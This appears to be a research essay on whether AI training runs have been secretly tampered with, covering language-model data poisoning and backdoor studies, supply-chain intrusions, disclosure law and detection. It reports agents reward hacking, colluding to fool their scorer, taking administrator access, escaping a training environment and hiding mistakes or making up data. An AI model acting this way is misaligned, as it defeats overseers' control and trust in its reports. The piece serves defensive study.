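*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from hidden changes, states as fact that Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes ways around models' safety rules, supposedly did this by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training.

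The source for this is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), which Pliny the Liberator co-wrote with Figueroa. They inferred that R1 had learned from Pliny's repository based on answers it gave without an internet connection. Under "Confirmation" they cite a social media post by Figueroa, and they report no statement from DeepSeek. R1 may well have been trained on the repository, since developers often train on public code, but it might have dropped its safety rules just as easily without it. Testing that would require training a similar model without Pliny's text. Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, but according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, that trick relied on the model's search tool finding text that Pliny had planted online, so it did not involve training.

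The closest events so far involve OpenAI's own models. Willison noticed that OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion begins on 7 May 2026 with a training run for an unreleased model, and suspects that training is key to what went wrong. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some of the models involved were undergoing reinforcement learning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Another internal model later found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

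OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "reward hacking and infrastructure tampering" together. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method the developers did not intend. When a model does this during training, its weights are adjusted using the undeserved score, so the model has in a sense corrupted its own training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but some can still slip through.

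Whether this counts as tampering depends on the third condition. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their tests. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reached a similar view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, and some worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. METR's summary of its conclusions reports no plan to shape a future model, but the investigation looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents from training. Someone who thinks purpose is irrelevant could reasonably argue that a counterexample already exists.

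An escape from a training environment differs from tampering because it does not by itself change the data, code or scores inside. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an internal research model got out of a restricted environment on 20 September through a gap in DNS filtering.

### The case that it has not happened

Most attackers in the public record wanted something they could use or sell quickly. The attacker behind the October release of LiteLLM was trying stolen credentials within hours. Poisoning a model takes much longer to benefit an attacker. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator cite an estimate of about six months between planting text online and seeing its effect in a new model. The attacker also cannot be sure there will be any effect.

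For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of the main suspects. They consider one scheme, in which an attacker poisons a model to favour certain shares and buys those shares before investors follow its advice. But the attacker would have to get the timing right, avoid regulators' attention and hope that investors listened to the model, so ransomware is a simpler way to make money.

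Governments have better reasons to tamper with a rival's models, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely culprits. But a government risks retaliation if caught, and has a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to use for break-ins. Banerjee and Aarne also think attacks that merely make a model worse are unlikely for now, because AI is not yet central to weapons development. A spy with access to a laboratory might prefer to keep copying its work, because tampering could expose the spy.

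The other obstacle is access to the training data. Laboratories keep most of the data for the later stages of training private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to reach it. Anyone can put text on the public web, but outsiders cannot be sure it will pass a laboratory's filters. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting material into the training data, and that the number of documents they need matters less.

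These arguments explain the behavior of the criminals who mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters, some of whom could apparently have altered models but did not. They apply less well to people who don't want money. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly want to spoil training data. An employee with a grievance already has access. Extortion could also make tampering profitable, because a laboratory might pay to learn which of its files an intruder had changed. After the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, it is also harder to assume that intruders can't reach a leading AI company's internal systems.

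### The case that it has happened unnoticed

An attacker who wants to stay hidden would change as little as possible. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many poisoned samples an attack needs. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

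The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

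The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
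|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

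So few documents would be very hard to find by reading samples. The filtered web collection for Olmo 3 contained 9.7 billion documents, so 250 would be about one in 39 million. A team that read a million random documents would have roughly a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250. Ordinary testing of the finished model would also be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because testers would have no reason to type the trigger.

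The study does not show that anyone can backdoor a frontier model with 250 web pages. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, and frontier models are much bigger. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a laboratory's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

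Two papers address some of these gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text that an attacker adds to other people's websites survives crawling and filtering, and concludes that training data can be poisoned this way. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data to give several models a hidden liking for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They tested 11 ways of cleaning the data before fine-tuning, and none reliably removed the poison. Even a language model told exactly how the attack worked could not filter it out.

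Audits of the trained models did better and sometimes revealed that something was wrong, though they were less successful when the behaviour depended on a trigger. In most of the experiments every example in the dataset was poisoned, and Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. An attacker using this method would probably have to control a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, which would be easier for a data supplier or an employee than for someone posting on the web.

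Clumsy tampering is easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that random changes to a model's weights make its error jump, which engineers can see by comparing saved checkpoints. They are less confident about detecting an attacker who secretly trains a different model and swaps its weights for the real ones, and they recommend signed checkpoints as a defence. Engineers would probably also notice general sabotage before release, as they reportedly did at ByteDance, so any tampering that remains undiscovered is more likely to be a narrow backdoor.

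Laboratories' own mistakes give some idea of how long a problem can last. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that an early version of the model sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in one of the company's published experiments. Transcripts of the experiment had accidentally entered the training data, and the company's filters had missed them. Anthropic noticed the problem because the model behaved oddly.

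Axios reports that OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that the models had been probing their surroundings and communicating more and more often during training, and that "this was not that hidden". If a leading laboratory can take weeks to act on visible misbehaviour, a few altered documents could easily remain in its data for years. These examples show that detection is unreliable, but they are not evidence that an attacker has exploited this.

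### The case that a laboratory noticed and said nothing

AI companies know of far more incidents than they have made public. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an evaluator would consider problematic (Mills, 2026). Many of these episodes were not yet public.

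The number is weak evidence about tampering because the episodes concern the behaviour of the companies' own models, such as attempts to avoid monitoring or escape from a test environment. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low failure rate produces a large total. The article does show that a long delay between discovery and publication is normal, and that a company can have much to investigate before the public hears of it.

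Disclosure has also been largely voluntary. On 16 September OpenAI published six cases in which models hid mistakes or made up data. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that the company also explained how it would disclose such incidents in future. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues at the same time.

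OpenAI's openness in 2026 is some evidence against a habit of concealment. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* collects embarrassing findings month by month. But the intrusion affected another company, Hugging Face, which published its first notice before OpenAI accepted responsibility. If somebody altered a training run and the laboratory caught it before release, no outsider would have anything to report. The laboratory could retrain the model and avoid alarming its customers. It might also have a good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account could help future attackers.

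The law does not close this gap. Three sets of rules apply or will soon apply to the largest developers:

| Rules | Who receives a report, and when | Tampering found before any harm | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office; under the code, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably reportable under the code if the breach is serious | Not required |
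| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Generally not reportable | Not required; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A state office, within 72 hours | Generally not reportable | Not required |

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has had no such result. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, but it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

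California's law requires large developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, but such a change is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. New York amended its law to follow California's more closely, with a shorter reporting deadline. A laboratory that discovered a backdoor, removed it and found no victims could therefore comply with all three sets of rules without telling the public. In California and New York, it would probably not have to tell the government either.

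### How much the silence shows

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the absence of public reports is weak evidence that no tampering has occurred. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone believes there is a 10% chance that an attacker has tampered with a frontier run. Suppose also that a laboratory would detect such tampering 30% of the time, and that the public would hear about 30% of the detected cases.

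The chance that a real case would become public is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If 100 out of 1,000 imaginary worlds contain tampering, it stays secret in 91 of them. The 900 worlds without tampering have no public case either. That makes 991 worlds with no public case, of which 91, or 9.2%, contain tampering. The lack of a public case therefore lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.2%.

The same method shows how the estimate would change if laboratories became better at detecting tampering or more willing to disclose it:

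| Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure | Happened unnoticed | Noticed but not disclosed | Total chance that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 7.2% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Much better detection alone reduces the total only from 9.2% to 7.5%. Its main effect would be that laboratories know about undisclosed cases they would previously have missed. The public record becomes very informative only if laboratories both detect and disclose tampering.

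Someone whose starting estimate was 50% would still be at about 48% after applying the original detection and disclosure rates. The lack of public reports should change both people's estimates very little, and they disagree almost entirely because of what they already believed about attackers' motives and access.

The absence of documented cases is better evidence that tampering is rare than that it has never happened. If 20 cases had occurred, each with a 91% chance of staying secret, the chance that all 20 stayed secret would be only about 15%, assuming the cases were independent. All 20 would be much more likely to stay secret if one skilled group were responsible, or if every laboratory had the same weakness in its monitoring.

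### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is the actual probability that tampering would be detected. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which government teams test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. If the defenders caught nearly every attempt without knowing when to expect it, undetected tampering would seem much less likely. The exercises would have to include both narrow backdoors and crude damage, because catching one is weak evidence that defenders would catch the other.

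Laboratories could also check old runs by comparing stored data with hashes recorded before training, confirming that each checkpoint followed from the previous one, and tracing unexplained changes to the person or program that made them. Even if no intruder could have altered the records, these checks would miss poisoned web pages that entered the data by the normal route, because their hashes would match. To find those, a laboratory would need to test both the data and the finished model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, recommends tracking where data came from and continuing to monitor a model's output after release.

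Evidence of concealment would have to come from other sources, such as confidential reports to regulators, testimony from former employees or documents from a lawsuit. California's yearly summaries could help a little, but the law does not require laboratories to report tampering that has hurt nobody, so a summary that lists no tampering would be almost no evidence that none had happened. A regulator could fix this by asking each laboratory for a yearly count of confirmed unauthorised changes to training systems, even if the count is zero. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a centre where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats, though its findings would probably stay secret as well.

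Researchers could test whether attackers are interested in tampering by adapting the decoys that security companies already use to study attacks on notebooks. A decoy could look like a laboratory's training data store and let intruders change the data. If intruders kept stealing the passwords and leaving the data alone, that would strengthen the argument that criminals, at least, have little motive to tamper. Intelligence services might recognise the decoy and stay away. Messages and search histories from attackers who have been caught might also show whether any of them had considered altering a model.

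## How the cases compare, and where threat models fall short

The table compares the cases by how someone got in, which assumption failed and who noticed. Duration means how long the access lasted or a malicious release stayed available.

| Case | Way in | Assumption that failed | Taken, or open to change | Duration | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Open registration on a code server | A login keeps strangers out | Source code, storage keys | Unknown | Outside researcher |
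| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Storage link in public code | The link opens only public models | 38 terabytes readable; models reportedly writable | Just under 3 years | Wiz |
| Kubeflow and Jupyter, 2020–2023 | Exposed web interfaces | Only colleagues will find the address | Computing power, cloud credentials | Unknown | Security companies |
| PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | Unclaimed name on PyPI | The installer prefers the project's own index | Keys and personal files | 6 days | Not disclosed |
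| PyTorch build system, 2023 | Pull request after a typo fix | A past contributor is trustworthy | Releases open to change | Nearly 10 weeks from report to claimed fix | Two researchers |
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Tokens in public code | Nobody will find the token | Well-known models and datasets open to change | Unknown | Lasso |
| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | Job interface on the internet | The network keeps strangers out | Computing power, password hashes; models within reach | Months, start uncertain | Oligo Security |
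| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Users' secrets (suspected) | Not disclosed | Hugging Face |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern's own access | Colleagues leave each other's jobs alone | Training jobs; allegedly code and weights | Ten days or about five months (disputed) | Colleagues |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Branch name in a pull request, later an old token | A test job can't affect a release | Users' computing power | About 13 hours in the first wave | Users |
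| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Scanner that could read a publishing token | A security tool is safe | Credentials | About 2.5 hours | A user |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Malicious release, route unclear | A familiar package is safe | Credentials | 42 minutes | Unclear |
| Mistral client, May 2026 | One developer's device | A developer's computer is safe | Credentials | About 3 hours | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Uploaded dataset | Data can't act on the machine that opens it | Credentials, five datasets; source code open to change | About 2.5 days | Hugging Face |
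| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key in public code | Two approvals mean two people | Credentials; control of users' machines | 1 h 45 min on PyPI | Upwind researcher |

In every case except ByteDance's, credentials were either the way in or something an intruder could take. Outsiders found nine of the 15 cases. Hugging Face detected both intrusions into its own systems, ByteDance's engineers found the suspicious files, and it is unclear who first noticed the other three.

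In at least six cases, somebody had already pointed out the weakness. Alex Birsan had publicised dependency confusion almost two years before the PyTorch package appeared, and another researcher had run code on a PyTorch build machine before Stawinski and Khan did. Ray's documentation had warned users about open clusters. Microsoft's scanner had found the storage link, Ultralytics had published an advisory about the same type of flaw, and LiteLLM had listed the exposed keys it needed to revoke.

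The malicious packages of 2026 lasted only hours because PyPI could withdraw them for everyone at once. Storage links and open clusters stayed open for months or years because nobody can close them all at once, and their owners may not notice anything wrong.

Other patterns rest on much less evidence. Only one intrusion began with a dataset, and only one case involved an insider. Malicious packages carried valid signatures in two cases, Ultralytics and LiteLLM's October release. The cases also aren't independent. Hugging Face accounts for three of them and LiteLLM for two, and the same criminals may have been behind several of the 2026 package attacks.

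### What published frameworks anticipated

A team planning for such attacks could have started from any of four published approaches. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) provides questions and a list of threats for Microsoft's security reviews. MITRE's ATLAS matrix groups attackers' techniques by purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries, recommends ten practices for protecting data.

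The table quotes the category or phrase in each that comes closest to the cases.

| Route | Marshall and colleagues | MITRE | Vassilev and colleagues | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | "Compromised Open Source Software Dependency" | "AI Software" | "Source code control" | General security advice only |
| Hijacked build system | "Compromised Software Update mechanism" | No supply-chain category of its own | "Source code control" | General security advice only |
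| Leaked link or token | "Attacking the ML Supply Chain" | "Valid Accounts" | "Model control" | "Classify data and use access controls" |
| Open cluster or notebook | General security advice only | "Lateral Movement" | Outside the taxonomy | "Secure training pipelines" |
| Dataset that attacks its reader | "uploads crafted training data payload to compromise your service" | "include traditional malware" | Outside the taxonomy | "Dataset verification", in part |
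| Insider | No category of its own | "Valid Accounts", in part | "Source code control" | "insider threats" |

Marshall and colleagues made the most accurate forecast. In one of their example attacks, a customer finds a flaw in a common open-source package and uploads crafted training data to break into the service. The Hugging Face intrusion followed nearly the same course more than six years later. Marshall and colleagues also wrote that training data stores belong in every threat model. Eight months after their guidance appeared, other Microsoft researchers published the link to their own storage account. The guidance covered that risk, but it was meant for security design reviews, and a researcher who posts a download link may never go through one.

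MITRE adds some techniques after attacks have happened, so it deserves less credit for foresight. Its entry on AI software, for example, cites the PyTorch nightly compromise as a source. MITRE does grade each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which shows that attackers have used malicious AI packages but that tampering with a container registry has so far only been demonstrated. MITRE also warned that malicious data could contain ordinary malware, in an entry on data last edited six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

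Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls, such as the training data or the model. Most of the cases concern an earlier step, how the attacker got that control. One of their categories, "source code control", closely matches the ByteDance allegations. Its examples are changes to the random number generator and to third-party libraries, and Tian's former colleagues accuse him of altering how PyTorch seeded its random shuffling. But the category is listed only for predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, and both ByteDance projects involved generative AI, which produces text or images.

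The taxonomy states that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, but it covers only supply chain attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models. The theft of credentials through LiteLLM is therefore outside its intended scope.

NSA and its partners concentrate on what a model might learn from bad data. They estimate that an attacker could buy enough expired web domains to poison some datasets for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. They also cite an analysis in which well-timed edits could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. None of the attackers in the table used either method. NSA's suggestion of adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples looks weaker now than it did in May 2025, because extra clean text gave little protection in later experiments by Souly and colleagues.

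NSA's advice to verify a dataset before taking it in has a more practical gap. A program has to open the dataset to check it, and at Hugging Face the agent attacked the program that opened the dataset. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to first test outside data on dedicated isolated systems. The agency added this advice in March 2026, four months before the intrusion, according to its summary of changes to the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

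### Five assumptions tested against the cases

Anyscale's original defence of Ray assumed that the internal network was safe. The two mining campaigns are a weak test of that assumption, because owners had opened their clusters to the internet and a firewall would have kept most of those attackers out. Better evidence comes from routes that a firewall could not block, such as the browser flaw in Ray and the Hugging Face agent's move from one worker to several clusters. The NSA recommends a "Zero Trust architecture", in which systems check every request wherever it comes from.

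Several of the affected systems were for research or testing, which teams may protect less carefully than live products. Attackers wanted the systems' keys and processors, which are just as useful before a product launches. *Development-time threats*, from the security non-profit OWASP, advises teams to extend the protection of live data to the development environment. It also warns that outside software running there could poison training data. Keeping research separate from commercial systems can still limit damage. ByteDance said its commercial operations were unaffected, although the research team lost months of work.

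The assumption that data can't run code was already doubtful for models, because pickle files can contain commands. For datasets, the only evidence against it is the Hugging Face intrusion. A scanner that looked only for executable content could have missed the HDF5 file used in the first step of that intrusion. In the account that Schneier reprints, the HDF5 file and the template injection both attacked the same data loader, which ran in Hugging Face's production cluster, so software that opened strangers' files was running alongside live services.

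The Ultralytics compromise and LiteLLM's October release show that a signed release can be unsafe. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns that a dataset's hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication. Signatures are more useful against an attacker who has stolen only a publishing token, as in the second wave of the Ultralytics attack.

Many leaked credentials allow changes, although people often think of a leak as a threat to secrecy. About 39% of the working tokens that Lasso found had write permission, as did most of the exposed container registries that Trend Micro found. These figures measure what attackers could have done, but in LiteLLM's case an attacker used a leaked master key to publish a malicious release. Read-only access can also lead to changes if the files contain other keys, as happened at Hugging Face.

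### Ordinary security failures, or something particular to training

How the attackers got in mostly supports the view that these were ordinary security failures. An attacker did not need to understand machine learning to use LiteLLM's unrevoked key or the flaw that Ultralytics had reintroduced, and both problems had standard remedies. Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was "easier to compromise software layers beneath AI/ML than attack the learning layer directly".

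The threat modelling blog Shostack + Friends criticises Microsoft's machine learning documents on similar grounds. The blog's author argues that one attack presented as new, involving a store of clinical images, is at least partly traditional tampering. The author would make this clearer by drawing the system and marking where the attackers are, but accepts that analysts using STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat, would probably need special training to discover attacks that fool a model with slightly altered inputs.

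The best case for the other view is ByteDance, where training runs were expensive and often failed for innocent reasons. The NSA's rule of thumb for models already in use is that gradual changes suggest natural drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. Goku's failures became more frequent over several weeks, so anyone who applied this rule to training might have ruled out sabotage, which would have been a mistake if the former colleagues are right.

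Training data is also hard to review. NSA concedes that web-crawled datasets have no trusted curators to catch malicious edits, and that it can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering the data. Hugging Face described its data-processing pipeline as the place "where AI platforms are uniquely exposed".

The third difference is that people can't read a model's weights the way they read source code. Microsoft revoked its storage link in two days, but that did not show whether someone had altered a model while the link was open. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary scanning helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods.

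There is less real-world evidence of data poisoning. The Australian Signals Directorate says joint reporting "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data, apparently referring to the NSA's document. The NSA says malicious actors use data poisoning but does not name a victim.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, recommends existing protections where they are sufficient, such as encrypting stored training data, and new ones for problems like hidden backdoors. This combination fits the cases well, because most of the intruders got in by ordinary means, but the difficulties specific to training begin when a team has to find out what they changed.

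Ordinary practice would not necessarily have prevented every compromise. Microsoft had a scanner and LiteLLM had an approval rule, and both failed. Anyone writing a threat model should therefore consider that such controls may fail, and answer a question that Marshall and colleagues put to reviewers: "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?"

### How a small laboratory might revise its threat model

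Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to recognise plant diseases. Volunteers upload photographs, and a script adds public images from the web. Once a month the laboratory rents eight graphics processors for three days at a total of $20 an hour, so each run costs $1,440.

The laboratory could set out its threat model like the one in *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, which wunderwuzzi23 wrote for an image classifier called Husky AI. The appendix groups threats by what they affect, beginning with the training images. wunderwuzzi23 advises keeping the threats in an issue tracker so that the team can review its decisions later.

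The costs below are invented but show the kinds of trade-off involved.

| Original entry | Revised entry | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers may label photographs wrongly | A file may attack the program that opens it | Open uploads in a temporary container with no keys or network access | Two days' work; slower uploads |
| A package may contain a known flaw | A new release may be malicious, even if signed | Approved hashes, a three-day wait and a read-only container image for training | One hour a week; later security fixes |
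| A thief may copy the images | A thief may also change images or checkpoints | A read-only key for the images; old versions and hashes in a separate account | $24 a month for 1.2 terabytes |
| Strangers can't reach the cluster | Someone may misuse a member's account or laptop | A login for every job; records that members can't edit | One day's work, plus time to read the records |
| An accurate model is sound | An altered model may still pass its tests | Repeat part of each run on another machine and compare the weights | $72 for one-twentieth of a run |

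The extra rental and storage come to $96 a month, or about 7% of the price of a run. Staff time would probably cost more.

Repeating part of a run is the least certain of these controls. If an intruder interfered with one of 20 equal segments, repeating a random segment would have a 5% chance of detecting the interference. Repeating five would raise the chance to 25% and the cost to $360. The comparison works only if the training program gives the same result each time, which may require slower settings.

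If the laboratory could make only one change, restricting its storage keys would be a sensible choice, because credentials played a part in 14 of the 15 cases. Isolating uploads should come next, since this laboratory accepts files from strangers. A team that used only its own photographs could do that later.

None of these controls would catch a web image poisoned before the script downloaded it, and repeating the run would reproduce its effect. The laboratory could stop using web images and accept a less accurate model, or keep them and document that it accepts the risk.
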